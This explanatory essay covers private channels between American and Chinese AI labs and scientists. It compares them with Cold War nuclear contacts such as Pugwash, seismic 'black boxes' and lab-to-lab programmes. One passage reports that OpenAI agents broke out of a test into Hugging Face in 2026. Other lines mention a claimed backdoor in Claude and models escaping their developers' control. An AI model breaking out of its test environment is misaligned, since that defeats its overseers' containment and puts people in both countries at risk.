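# Direct channels between AI labs and scientists across rival nations

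## What are these channels, and what are they for?

Direct channels between AI labs and scientists in rival nations let people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence talk to their counterparts in a competing country without going through either government. The main rivals are the United States and China, whose companies lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These contacts include recurring meetings of scientists, office visits, and exchanges between companies. Nuclear scientists kept up similar contacts during the Cold War, most famously at the Pugwash conferences.

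People who favour such contacts hope to steady a competition in which each side knows little about the other's work. The hard test is a breakthrough large enough to change a rival's view of who is ahead. If an American lab made one, a channel would pass the test if someone at the lab could tell a Chinese counterpart something true about it that the counterpart would believe and that would leave Beijing calmer than before.

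### Who is involved

The leading developers on the American side are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Several of the Chinese firms release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so American engineers often know the Chinese models without having met the people who built them.

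Scientists and non-profits do much of the convening. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, are among the researchers behind the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Chinese and Western scientists together. Concordia AI, a non-profit in Beijing, hosts discussions and briefs foreigners on Chinese safety work. The Brookings Institution in Washington runs a dialogue with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. All this is cheap by the standards of foreign policy: a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, according to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. (Founders Pledge is a charity that has funded or advised on grants to several of these dialogues, so it has a stake in their working.)

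### The tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the term "Track Two diplomacy" in the early 1980s, according to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), though people had practised it under other names long before. The definitions below follow *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a guide from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks.

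Track 1 means talks between officials. The current example is the US-China dialogue on AI that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start in May 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two sides had held a first session by Xi's September visit to Washington. They then agreed to set up an official channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

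Track 1.5 dialogues bring together private experts and officials who attend in an unofficial capacity. On 25 August 2026, Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing for the third round of one such dialogue. The agenda included AI and trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

Track 2 dialogues involve only private experts. One example is the Brookings-Tsinghua talks on AI and national security. R. David Edelman drew on his seven years in those talks in *From Geneva*, a Brookings interview from the summer of 2026. Concordia AI counts twelve Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West.

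Track 1.5 and Track 2 are less distinct than their numbers suggest, because participants on both sides usually brief their governments afterwards, and everyone involved knows this. Founders Pledge adds that Chinese participants attend only with the party-state's permission. So "private" here means that no official is speaking for a government, even though governments usually hear about the discussions.

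A scientists' dialogue is a kind of Track 2 in which researchers from rival countries meet regularly in private and usually issue a joint statement at the end. The main example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) treats the joint statements from two of the Dialogues' meetings as significant products of unofficial diplomacy on AI.

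A lab-to-lab channel is direct contact between organisations that develop AI, and it need not involve diplomacy. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Both companies are American and can also share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A recent contact across the Pacific went through an intermediary, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety group that builds no frontier models. In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to brief technical staff on China's approach to AI safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia hosts. The OpenAI briefing was useful, but staff heard about the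 Chinese labs from a well-informed outsider rather than from the labs themselves.

### Why a rival's progress alarms people

A state can count a rival's missile silos using satellite images, but it cannot observe what an unreleased model can do in the same way. News of an advance may arrive late, and as rumour or marketing. Founders Pledge argues that the danger of overestimating an adversary is greatest where outsiders cannot check its capabilities, as with software, although the hardware behind a large AI project may still leave traces.

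Political scientists describe a trap called the security dilemma, in which one state feels insecure and strengthens itself. Its rival cannot tell whether this is defence or preparation for attack, so it assumes the worst and does the same, which the first state takes as confirmation of its fears. Both end up less safe, although neither meant harm. In AI, the equivalent would be more chips, faster training and less time for testing.

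Founders Pledge gives a historical example of what more contact between experts might have prevented. After President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, Soviet decision-makers apparently suspected a trick, and the Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, who later defected from that programme, wrote that he had taken continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick, a US Army site, as evidence of a hidden American effort. More contact might have helped, but by Alibek's account, the Soviets were sure the hidden programme existed even when their spies could find no proof of it, so they could have dismissed a visiting American biologist as part of the trick.

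When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close a Chinese open-weight model had come to the American frontier, as it had been by DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes the ensuing argument in Washington over whether Chinese firms had reached this level by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards. Separately, a Chinese government database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using it. Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, fears a cycle of escalation. She documents threats and restrictions, but it is harder to show whether either side also trained models faster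 because of Kimi K3. Moonshot's engineers were best placed to say how they had built the model, but Washington had no obvious way to ask them and believe the answer.

### Three jobs

Labs and scientists might use a private channel to correct a false alarm, warn of a danger that both sides share, or prepare ideas that governments later adopt.

The best example of a corrected false alarm comes from outside AI. In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker, then at the Defense Department, told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials passed this fear along through Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues. It reached the Pentagon's leaders, who called their counterparts and told them that no attack was coming. The account of the private channel's part rests on that one unnamed person.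 If it is right, private experts relayed the fear, but the reassurance came from officials. General Mark Milley could calm his Chinese counterpart because he was in a position to know about an attack, whereas a professor could only have guessed.

Founders Pledge also sketches an AI version. Suppose one country's spies see a rival amassing computing power and conclude that a huge training run is about to start. Scientists who know colleagues in the rival country from a dialogue could write and ask them whether this is true. This is harder than the 2020 case, because the colleagues may not know the answer or may not be allowed to share it.

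Warning of a shared danger requires less trust from the listener. If American biologists learned of a technique that would help terrorists but not armies, they would want Chinese biologists to know too, and the Chinese would have little reason to suspect a bluff. Xiao's closest AI example dates from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An open model from China's Z.ai reportedly helped to contain them. Xiao takes this as a sign of how much international cooperation matters when AI fails unexpectedly. But the help came from a published model, so the case is weak evidence about whether engineers in the two countries would have warned each other.

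Preparing ideas is the slowest of the three jobs, but it has produced the most results. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, joined a Track 2 dialogue on military AI around 2020. In remarks published by CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, he recalled that the Chinese and American participants meant different things by lethal autonomous weapons and "were talking past each other" until both sides put their definitions on paper. Resolving such misunderstandings privately keeps them from surfacing in public when official negotiators meet. Officials can also have private participants suggest an idea they would not risk proposing themselves, so that nobody loses face if the other side rejects it.

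Governments may not want the ideas. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had taken part in US-China dialogues and six people from Track 2 and AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups generally thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. A survey of thirteen people drawn from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals can't settle much, but the more doubtful group did have direct experience of talks with Chinese officials.

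None of these jobs involves negotiating for a government. When Concordia's staff toured the United States, American researchers wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did the same. A Beijing non-profit can report what Chinese experts think about that, but it cannot make promises for China, just as OpenAI cannot make them for the United States. An American who tried might break the Logan Act of 1799, which makes certain unauthorised diplomatic negotiations a crime. These channels are even less able to enforce an agreement. Kimmel points to the pledge against commercial cyber-theft from Xi's 2015 state visit, which two governments made at the highest level and could not enforce.

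### Why not leave it to governments?

Governments started talking again in 2026, but part of the case for private contact is that most of the people who understand frontier models don't work for the state. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities hold the knowledge and governments hold the power to decide. The American government's own knowledge is scattered. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI, and finds that none of them is clearly responsible for testing models. China has a similar problem, though it takes a different form.

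This argument is stronger for hypothetical channels than for existing ones. Most participants in recent Track 2 dialogues on AI have been foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry, according to an article in China-US Focus. Dialogues with that makeup have the same gap in expertise as the governments.

People who attend in a personal capacity can also go beyond the official line and explore a compromise without committing anyone to it, as USIP's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* explains. Organisers told Founders Pledge that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in formal sessions and are more likely to talk candidly afterwards, so the charity defends paying for drinks after the sessions.

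Official talks also often stop. American and Chinese officials met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, then held no other official AI dialogue for more than two years. China suspended several military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis phone line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Experts kept meeting about AI throughout the two-year gap in official AI talks. Companies can also take part in international agreements when their governments do not. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Zhipu AI signed the corporate safety pledges, while China did not join the governments' statement.

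Politics still affects private contact. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have increasingly limited chances to meet, and she wants protection for scientists who fear that joining a technical discussion could make future travel harder.

### The case against

Sceptics point out that a scientist's assurance binds no one. The scientist's government may change its mind, or may never have told the scientist the truth, so even an honest scientist can pass on a false assurance.

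The government may also be using the channel. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. Founders Pledge also warns of disinformation, including exaggerated claims about military strength, which could speed up the race that the dialogue is meant to slow. As a precedent, the KGB and the East German Stasi funded parts of the Western peace movement and placed agents in it. Even without spies, a careless expert can do damage. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites the risks of spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems and of accidentally revealing what one's own side can do.

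Americans see the intelligence value too. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talking to Chinese officials about AI gives Washington "visibility into where China is going". Without those talks, she argued, it would have no chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She was defending official talks, but a Chinese scientist who read that might hesitate to answer an American colleague's questions.

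Defenders of Track 2 reply that if the aim is to reassure the other government, a spy at the table is a fast way to deliver the message. One American participant in talks on AI and biological risks has said as much. But this works only if the spy's superiors believe the report. In one Track 2 exercise, participants imagined that a faulty algorithm had caused one country's weapon to kill another country's pilot, and that the first country said so. An official who described the session to DefenseScoop (2024) said the group saw very quickly that, between rivals like the United States and China, "nobody's going to believe either side".

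## What did scientists and laboratories achieve between nuclear rivals?

Rivals disbelieved each other at least as much in the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists began meeting to talk about nuclear weapons. The scientists overcame this disbelief several times, mostly when one side let the other take its own measurements. But in 1962, private conversations made matters worse just as a ban on all nuclear tests seemed within reach.

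### Pugwash

The meetings grew out of a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it just before he died. It warned of thermonuclear war and called on scientists to meet and look for ways to prevent it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb project, also signed it, and he tells the story in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001).

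Cyrus Eaton, a businessman from Ohio, offered to pay for a meeting in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists came in July 1957, from ten countries including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Rotblat thought it more likely than not that they would fall out. They agreed on most of the agenda, and he put this down largely to the kind of people they were. About 70% were physicists, who knew each other or each other's papers and trusted each other to be honest about facts. (Rotblat was a physicist himself, so he may not be the most neutral judge.)

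Pugwash never wrote a constitution, but it had firm customs. Participants represented only themselves. Organisers kept journalists out, especially from small meetings that aimed to influence governments on immediate political problems. When Rotblat and a colleague polled British and American scientists on what Pugwash should do next, very few wanted large public meetings that passed resolutions.

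An idea from these meetings could reach a government only if its officials listened to someone who attended. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not want its delegation to look weaker than the Western one, so it sent its best people, including the physicists Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm. Rotblat says they were not afraid to depart from official policy, and that Soviet decision-makers listened to them.

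Governments also tried to use Pugwash. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat thought the congress was propaganda and got the request turned down. Topchiev then took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing it, because he knew Pugwash would be useless to Moscow if the West stopped trusting it. Western governments at first dismissed the participants as communists or dupes, but a few years later they decided Pugwash was genuine and, by Rotblat's account, tried to use it too.

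Admirers credit Pugwash with wide influence. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels writes that it influenced the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Pugwash's own newsletter (1964) claimed there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations. Such lists are easy to draw up because Pugwash discussed nearly every arms-control idea of the period, so it is more informative to trace what happened to a single idea.

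### The black boxes

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Experts mostly agreed on how to detect tests in the air or the sea. Deep underground tests were harder to identify because they give off little besides seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the only method that experts then accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant seismometer should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. Western experts pointed out that a cheat could defeat this method by swapping a few wires in the seismometer, so that upward motion was recorded as downward. They therefore wanted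 international supervision of the stations and inspectors who could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but Soviet negotiators expected the inspectors to be spies.

At the Tenth Pugwash Conference, held in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed, unstaffed seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", to get round both objections. In March 1963, the Federation of American Scientists told its members that the stations would stand in the main earthquake zones, and that either an international body or the other side would have some control over the equipment and data collection. No foreign staff would need to live in the Soviet Union, and Soviet technicians could not secretly tamper with the instruments.

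The idea became part of negotiations within months. After the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet government said it would consider black boxes, and in November it proposed them at the disarmament talks in Geneva. A few weeks later it suggested three sites and agreed that international staff could help install the equipment.

Moscow wanted the boxes to replace both the supervised stations and the inspections, while Western governments saw them as an addition. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told Parliament that the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified tremors but would not remove the need for verification, according to Hansard (1962). Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that he was "highly skeptical of the so called Pugwash reports" because no trained American seismologist had attended the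 conference, which was a fair objection in a dispute about seismology.

American and Soviet officials then discussed particular sites and exchanged data on background noise there. The Americans thought they might manage with seven stations, and the Soviets would accept three. The talks ended on 31 January 1963 without a deal.

That July, negotiators met in Moscow. The American delegation included one seismologist, Frank Press, and tried to arrange for him to meet Soviet colleagues, but the Soviets replied that these colleagues were all away or unavailable. Ten days after the talks opened, the three governments settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Because underground testing remained legal, the treaty did not require black boxes, and its text did not mention verification. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried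 out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

The six scientists had presented a new idea to deadlocked governments, which is as much as anyone can reasonably expect from a private meeting. The governments still could not agree on the number of inspections.

### Two or three inspections, or eight to ten?

The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, believed that Kennedy would accept two to four inspections a year. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *Looking Back*, Khrushchev therefore persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to agree to two or three. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed. The Soviets traced his belief to private conversations with two Americans.

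One of them was Dean, who had talked with Kuznetsov in New York in the autumn of 1962. Kuznetsov later told the Geneva conference that Dean had offered three automatic stations and three inspections. Dean (1963) denied this in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. He wrote that Kuznetsov had proposed two or three inspections, and that he had replied "emphatically no" and named a figure nearer to eight or ten. A State Department colleague was present at the later and longer of the two conversations, and Dean said he had reported it to the department. But by his own account he had also promised that the Soviets would find the Americans "reasonable" once they accepted inspections in principle, and Kuznetsov reminded him that he had once spoken of a "small" number. Kuznetsov could have taken that as an invitation to open with a low number.

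The other American was Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, though the evidence about him is third-hand. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and peace campaigner, described his conversations in Moscow to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Rusk noted that a Soviet contact named Zhukov claimed Wiesner had told him that two or three inspections would be enough. Zhukov added that Soviet leaders felt they had been "hoodwinked".

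In a 1986 interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Wiesner did not discuss that conversation but said that the exact number of inspections "really didn't matter" and that five would have been a good compromise. Most of his colleagues never expected to carry out even one. They wanted the right to inspect mainly so that opponents at home couldn't claim the Soviets were cheating undetected.

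If Wiesner talked like that in 1962, he may have given a Soviet acquaintance an accurate picture of what American scientists thought, but a bad guide to what Kennedy could sign. Senators had warned Kennedy that they might not approve a treaty, and the number of inspections mattered much more to their votes than to the seismology. Khrushchev had a similar problem. According to Wiesner, Khrushchev later said he hadn't dared go back to his colleagues with a higher number, because they would have said Kennedy was playing him for a fool.

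The scientific case for eight to ten inspections was also weaker than it looked. Dean had been using a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists had once put the number of such tremors at no more than 60 a year, which gave twelve inspections, and the Americans' higher count gave up to twenty. But by August 1962, new American research had cut the estimate to ten or fifteen a year above the magnitude that negotiators had been using as a threshold. At Dean's ratio, that gave two or three inspections, the same as Khrushchev's number. Counting smaller tremors would have raised the number again, and by then the Americans wanted a treaty with no threshold. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist had told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion, but Richards and Zavales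 put the true figure at approximately zero.

Another private channel repaired some of the damage. Kennedy had written to Khrushchev that there "appears to have been some misunderstanding", in a letter published by the American Presidency Project, but the letter did not settle the dispute. In March 1963 Kennedy spent 80 minutes with Cousins at the White House and asked him to go back to Moscow. Cousins found Khrushchev angry and suspicious. After six hours Khrushchev accepted that the dispute had been "an honest misunderstanding", though he said the next move was Kennedy's. Wittner's quotations from these talks come from Cousins's own memoir, which may overstate his role. But unlike Wiesner in his reported remark, Cousins was speaking on Kennedy's instructions, which Kennedy repeated by telephone the day before Cousins left.

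### The stations at Semipalatinsk

Scientists could also reject accurate data from the other side. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, in Soviet Central Asia. The Soviets reported that its seismic waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist, rejected the claim because the Soviets had supplied no details to confirm it. By modern estimates the Soviets were about right. Rock in that part of Asia carries seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, so the same explosion looks bigger from a distance.

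Twenty-five years later this difference was still causing trouble. A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and Americans accused the Soviets of exceeding it. Richards and Zavales give formulas that later researchers worked out for the two test sites, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

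The second formula gives a magnitude of about 6.1 for a Soviet test at exactly the legal limit. An analyst using the Nevada formula would have concluded from that magnitude that the Soviets had exploded about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts were already correcting for part of this gap by the mid-1980s, but nobody could settle the size of the correction without measuring the rock.

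A private agreement gave scientists the chance to take seismic measurements around Soviet and American nuclear test sites. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985, and Reagan had declined to join him. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, both wanted a non-governmental system for detecting tests. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives a participants' account. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around each country's test site. Velikhov sought his government's approval over a weekend, and the two organisations signed on 28 May.

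American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July 1986. That day, the Soviet leadership told the foreign ministry to inform Washington that it supported the scientists' agreement, in a decision headed *On building seismic stations* (1986). The American side needed official help too. The NRDC's chairman used his connections in the Reagan administration to speed up permission to ship the seismometers. Two years passed before the NRDC could bring Soviet seismologists to Nevada.

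Three stations stood around Semipalatinsk, with permanent seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The team chose instruments that record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, because small explosions are easier to detect at those frequencies. The Soviets had stopped testing, so there were no nuclear explosions to record in 1986. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions in the region to find out how sensitive the stations were and how well the rock carried the waves. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) said the project was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, and also promised better estimates of the size of tests.

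The project weakened the claim that the Soviets would never allow monitoring on their territory. Amramina and Pilipenko's *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American project") also credits it with showing that allegations of Soviet breaches of the 150-kiloton limit were mistaken, and with restarting stalled talks. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a moratorium on American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. One of the congressional staff behind the measure had attended a workshop in Moscow.

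Yet the Reagan administration kept testing. Supporters of a ban did not have enough votes in the Senate until 1992, when the resulting law stopped American tests and required talks on a full ban. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The United States still has not ratified it, though every nuclear power except North Korea has complied with it since 1998, according to von Hippel and his co-authors. Better seismology removed one objection to a ban, but many opponents had other objections, chiefly that they wanted to go on developing weapons.

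In 1987 Velikhov also took three members of Congress and two American journalists to a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The US government had said the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and some feared it was part of a system for fighting a nuclear war. The visitors saw that it was an early-warning radar. It was not protected against nearby nuclear blasts, and its wavelength was too long for managing a battle. Its location still violated the treaty, as the Soviet foreign minister admitted two years later.

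In 1989 Velikhov took another American group to Sary Shagan, a test site in Kazakhstan. The Pentagon had publicly claimed that a laser there was part of a secret Soviet version of Reagan's planned missile shield. The visitors found only low-powered lasers. The operators said they hadn't even managed to detect a reflection from a satellite fitted with a reflector for the purpose.

The Sary Shagan visit comes closest in the nuclear record to answering a false alarm about a breakthrough. One side suspected that the other had a powerful new laser weapon, and private experts went to inspect it. The visit worked because such a laser is large, sits in a known place, and has limits that a physicist can judge by walking around it. Even so, the visitors could vouch only for the site they saw, and they saw it because Gorbachev's government let them in.

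### The weapons laboratories

Weapons designers were the last to join these exchanges. In 1988 the US and Soviet governments let weapons scientists measure a nuclear test at each other's sites, which brought together designers who had spent their careers working against each other. Between 1990 and 1993, researchers from NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists ran workshops with a reform-minded official in the Soviet foreign ministry, and scientists from the weapons laboratories attended.

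At one of these workshops, in Washington in October 1991, MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that highly enriched uranium from surplus warheads could be diluted and sold as reactor fuel. The conversation led Russia to dilute and sell 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads over the following two decades. The fuel brought in roughly $17 billion and met about half the needs of American nuclear power stations. Neff had no authority to offer a deal, but Mikhailov could take the idea to a minister and soon became the minister himself.

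In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union broke up, the directors of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories visited their American counterparts, Los Alamos and Livermore. The American directors then flew to the closed cities that housed the Russian laboratories, which Soviet maps had left out. Staff from both sides began with shared research in physics. By 1994 they were also working on preventing the theft of plutonium and uranium, with better locks, detectors at the exits and reliable records of how much material each site held. The two governments owned the laboratories and approved and paid for the work. It was called "lab-to-lab" because the scientists worked out most of the details directly with each other.

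The United States started a smaller programme with China in 1994. American laboratories worked with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and with other Chinese institutes. They discussed how to verify a test ban and how to guard and account for nuclear material. In 1998, at an institute in Beijing, the two sides demonstrated a joint system for protecting such material.

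A year later the programme was over. In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on America's most advanced warheads. The report treated scientific exchanges with the laboratories as an opening for Chinese spies, which made further exchanges hard for any administration to defend. But the most notorious theft it alleged, of information about the W-88 warhead, would have happened before the exchanges began. Prosecutors never charged the best-known suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, with passing secrets to China, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. General suspicion of Chinese espionage ended the programme, without anyone having to show that the programme itself had leaked anything.

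*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines why states share nuclear safety technology with some rivals but not others. A central example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a warhead. In the early 1960s, American officials talked publicly about these locks, partly hoping the Soviets would copy them. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to help. It had similar reasons to help China in the 1990s and Pakistan after 2001, but it refused to give either country the locks. It gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites instead.

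Ding's explanation is the complexity of the technology. A government can share a simple safeguard by describing it. The more advanced locks are part of the warhead, so helping a rival install one means discussing how the warhead works, and engineers can learn much of the necessary skill only by working side by side. That requires trust between the two groups. Americans and Russians built some through years of joint work in the 1990s, but Americans and Chinese had hardly started when the Cox report appeared. If Ding is right, engineers whose governments wait for a crisis before letting them meet probably won't be able to help each other much.

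### Did the scientists change policy?

In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case that scientists and doctors who worked across the Iron Curtain shaped Soviet decisions on arms control from Khrushchev's time to Gorbachev's. Sceptics think these networks had negligible influence and credit Reagan with ending the Cold War. Milder sceptics think leaders turned to scientists when they were useful and ignored them otherwise.

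The seismic stations fit that milder view fairly well. Gorbachev announced his moratorium nine months before the NRDC signed any agreement. He wanted people to see that he meant it, and having American scientists near Semipalatinsk was excellent publicity. But private experts designed the project and brought it to his government, which then endorsed it. Without them, he might not have known that seismometers could help prove his sincerity.

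Evangelista has better evidence, I think, in the Soviet response to Reagan's missile shield.

 

In March 1983 Reagan announced a plan for defences in space that he said would make Soviet missiles "impotent and obsolete". Had it worked, it would have been an alarming breakthrough. Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, had by then discussed arms control at length with senior American physicists. Sagdeev led studies that advised against copying the American programme and recommended much cheaper ways to defeat it. The Soviet leadership learned from its own scientists that the shield had serious limits, so it did not have to trust an American assurance. It is hard to say how much those scientists owed to their American contacts, because Velikhov had built high-powered lasers himself and had already reviewed Soviet proposals for similar defences.

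Contacts achieved much less when leaders had no interest in a deal. In 1961, during a moratorium on nuclear testing, Wiesner visited Russians he knew at Kennedy's suggestion. He came back convinced that the talks were making no progress, but unsure whether the Soviets would resume testing. That August they ended the moratorium and began their largest series of tests yet, which they had evidently been preparing for some time. Wiesner had correctly sensed the mood, but he had not learned that the Soviets would resume testing, which was what Washington most needed to know.

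In a forum published by ISSF, Evangelista wrote that newer historical work on the Soviet side offers "a much richer story than I was able to tell". The cases here suggest that scientists had limited influence. They gave leaders who already wanted an agreement better ideas for reaching one, and they sometimes talked their own governments out of a panic, but they could not make Reagan want a test ban.

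### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

AI researchers share some of the conditions that helped the physicists. A fairly small number of them understand the most capable models, and many know each other's papers, as the physicists at Pugwash did. They also face a common danger, because a model that escapes its developer's control could harm people in both countries, much as a stolen warhead could.

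Ownership is a large difference between the nuclear case and AI. Velikhov could open a radar station to visitors because the state owned it and he had Gorbachev's support. A frontier model typically belongs to a private company, whose investors expect it to guard the methods that keep it ahead. An engineer who explained to a Chinese colleague how a new model worked might reassure Beijing, but would also be giving away trade secrets. Gardels worries that the billions invested in AI have left "the most ambitious and least cautious" in control, and he looks to disinterested scientists as a counterweight. Those scientists may be the easiest to trust, but fewer of them than company engineers will have seen the newest models.

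Private contacts can move quickly. The NRDC had seismologists in Kazakhstan six weeks after signing its agreement, but governments took ten more years to finish a treaty. An AI company may release several generations of models in that time, so a carefully negotiated test could be out of date before anyone used it.

Secrecy can let a false alarm persist even inside one country. Before the 1960 election, Wiesner knew from classified evidence that the Soviets were not deploying the missiles that Americans feared. He felt he could not tell Kennedy's campaign team, which was making the supposed "missile gap" a main theme. Kennedy learned the truth after the election, but his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, still argued for a thousand missiles. Wiesner recalled McNamara reasoning that Congress would never accept fewer after all the talk of a gap.

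The physicists could also use seismometers to detect waves from an underground nuclear explosion in another country, even if its government wanted to keep the test secret. AI researchers lack this advantage because an unreleased model's abilities produce no comparable signal.

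## What do Chinese and Western AI scientists agree on when they meet?

No instrument can detect AI capabilities from afar the way seismometers detect nuclear tests, so AI scientists in rival countries mostly have to ask each other what their models can do. Their best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants have signed five joint statements since 2023. They agree that advanced AI could escape human control, that developers should have to prove their systems safe, and that the US and Chinese governments should work together against terrorists and criminals who use AI. But they have not asked either side to tell the other when it makes a breakthrough.

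### How the dialogues work

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao started the series with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. They modeled it on Pugwash. The first meeting was on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025). Less than two weeks later, governments held an AI summit at Bletchley Park.

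The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, supports the dialogues and takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS. Its staff also sign the statements. One staff member, Saad Siddiqui, is first author on the 2025 paper that called two of the statements significant, so that praise was not fully independent.

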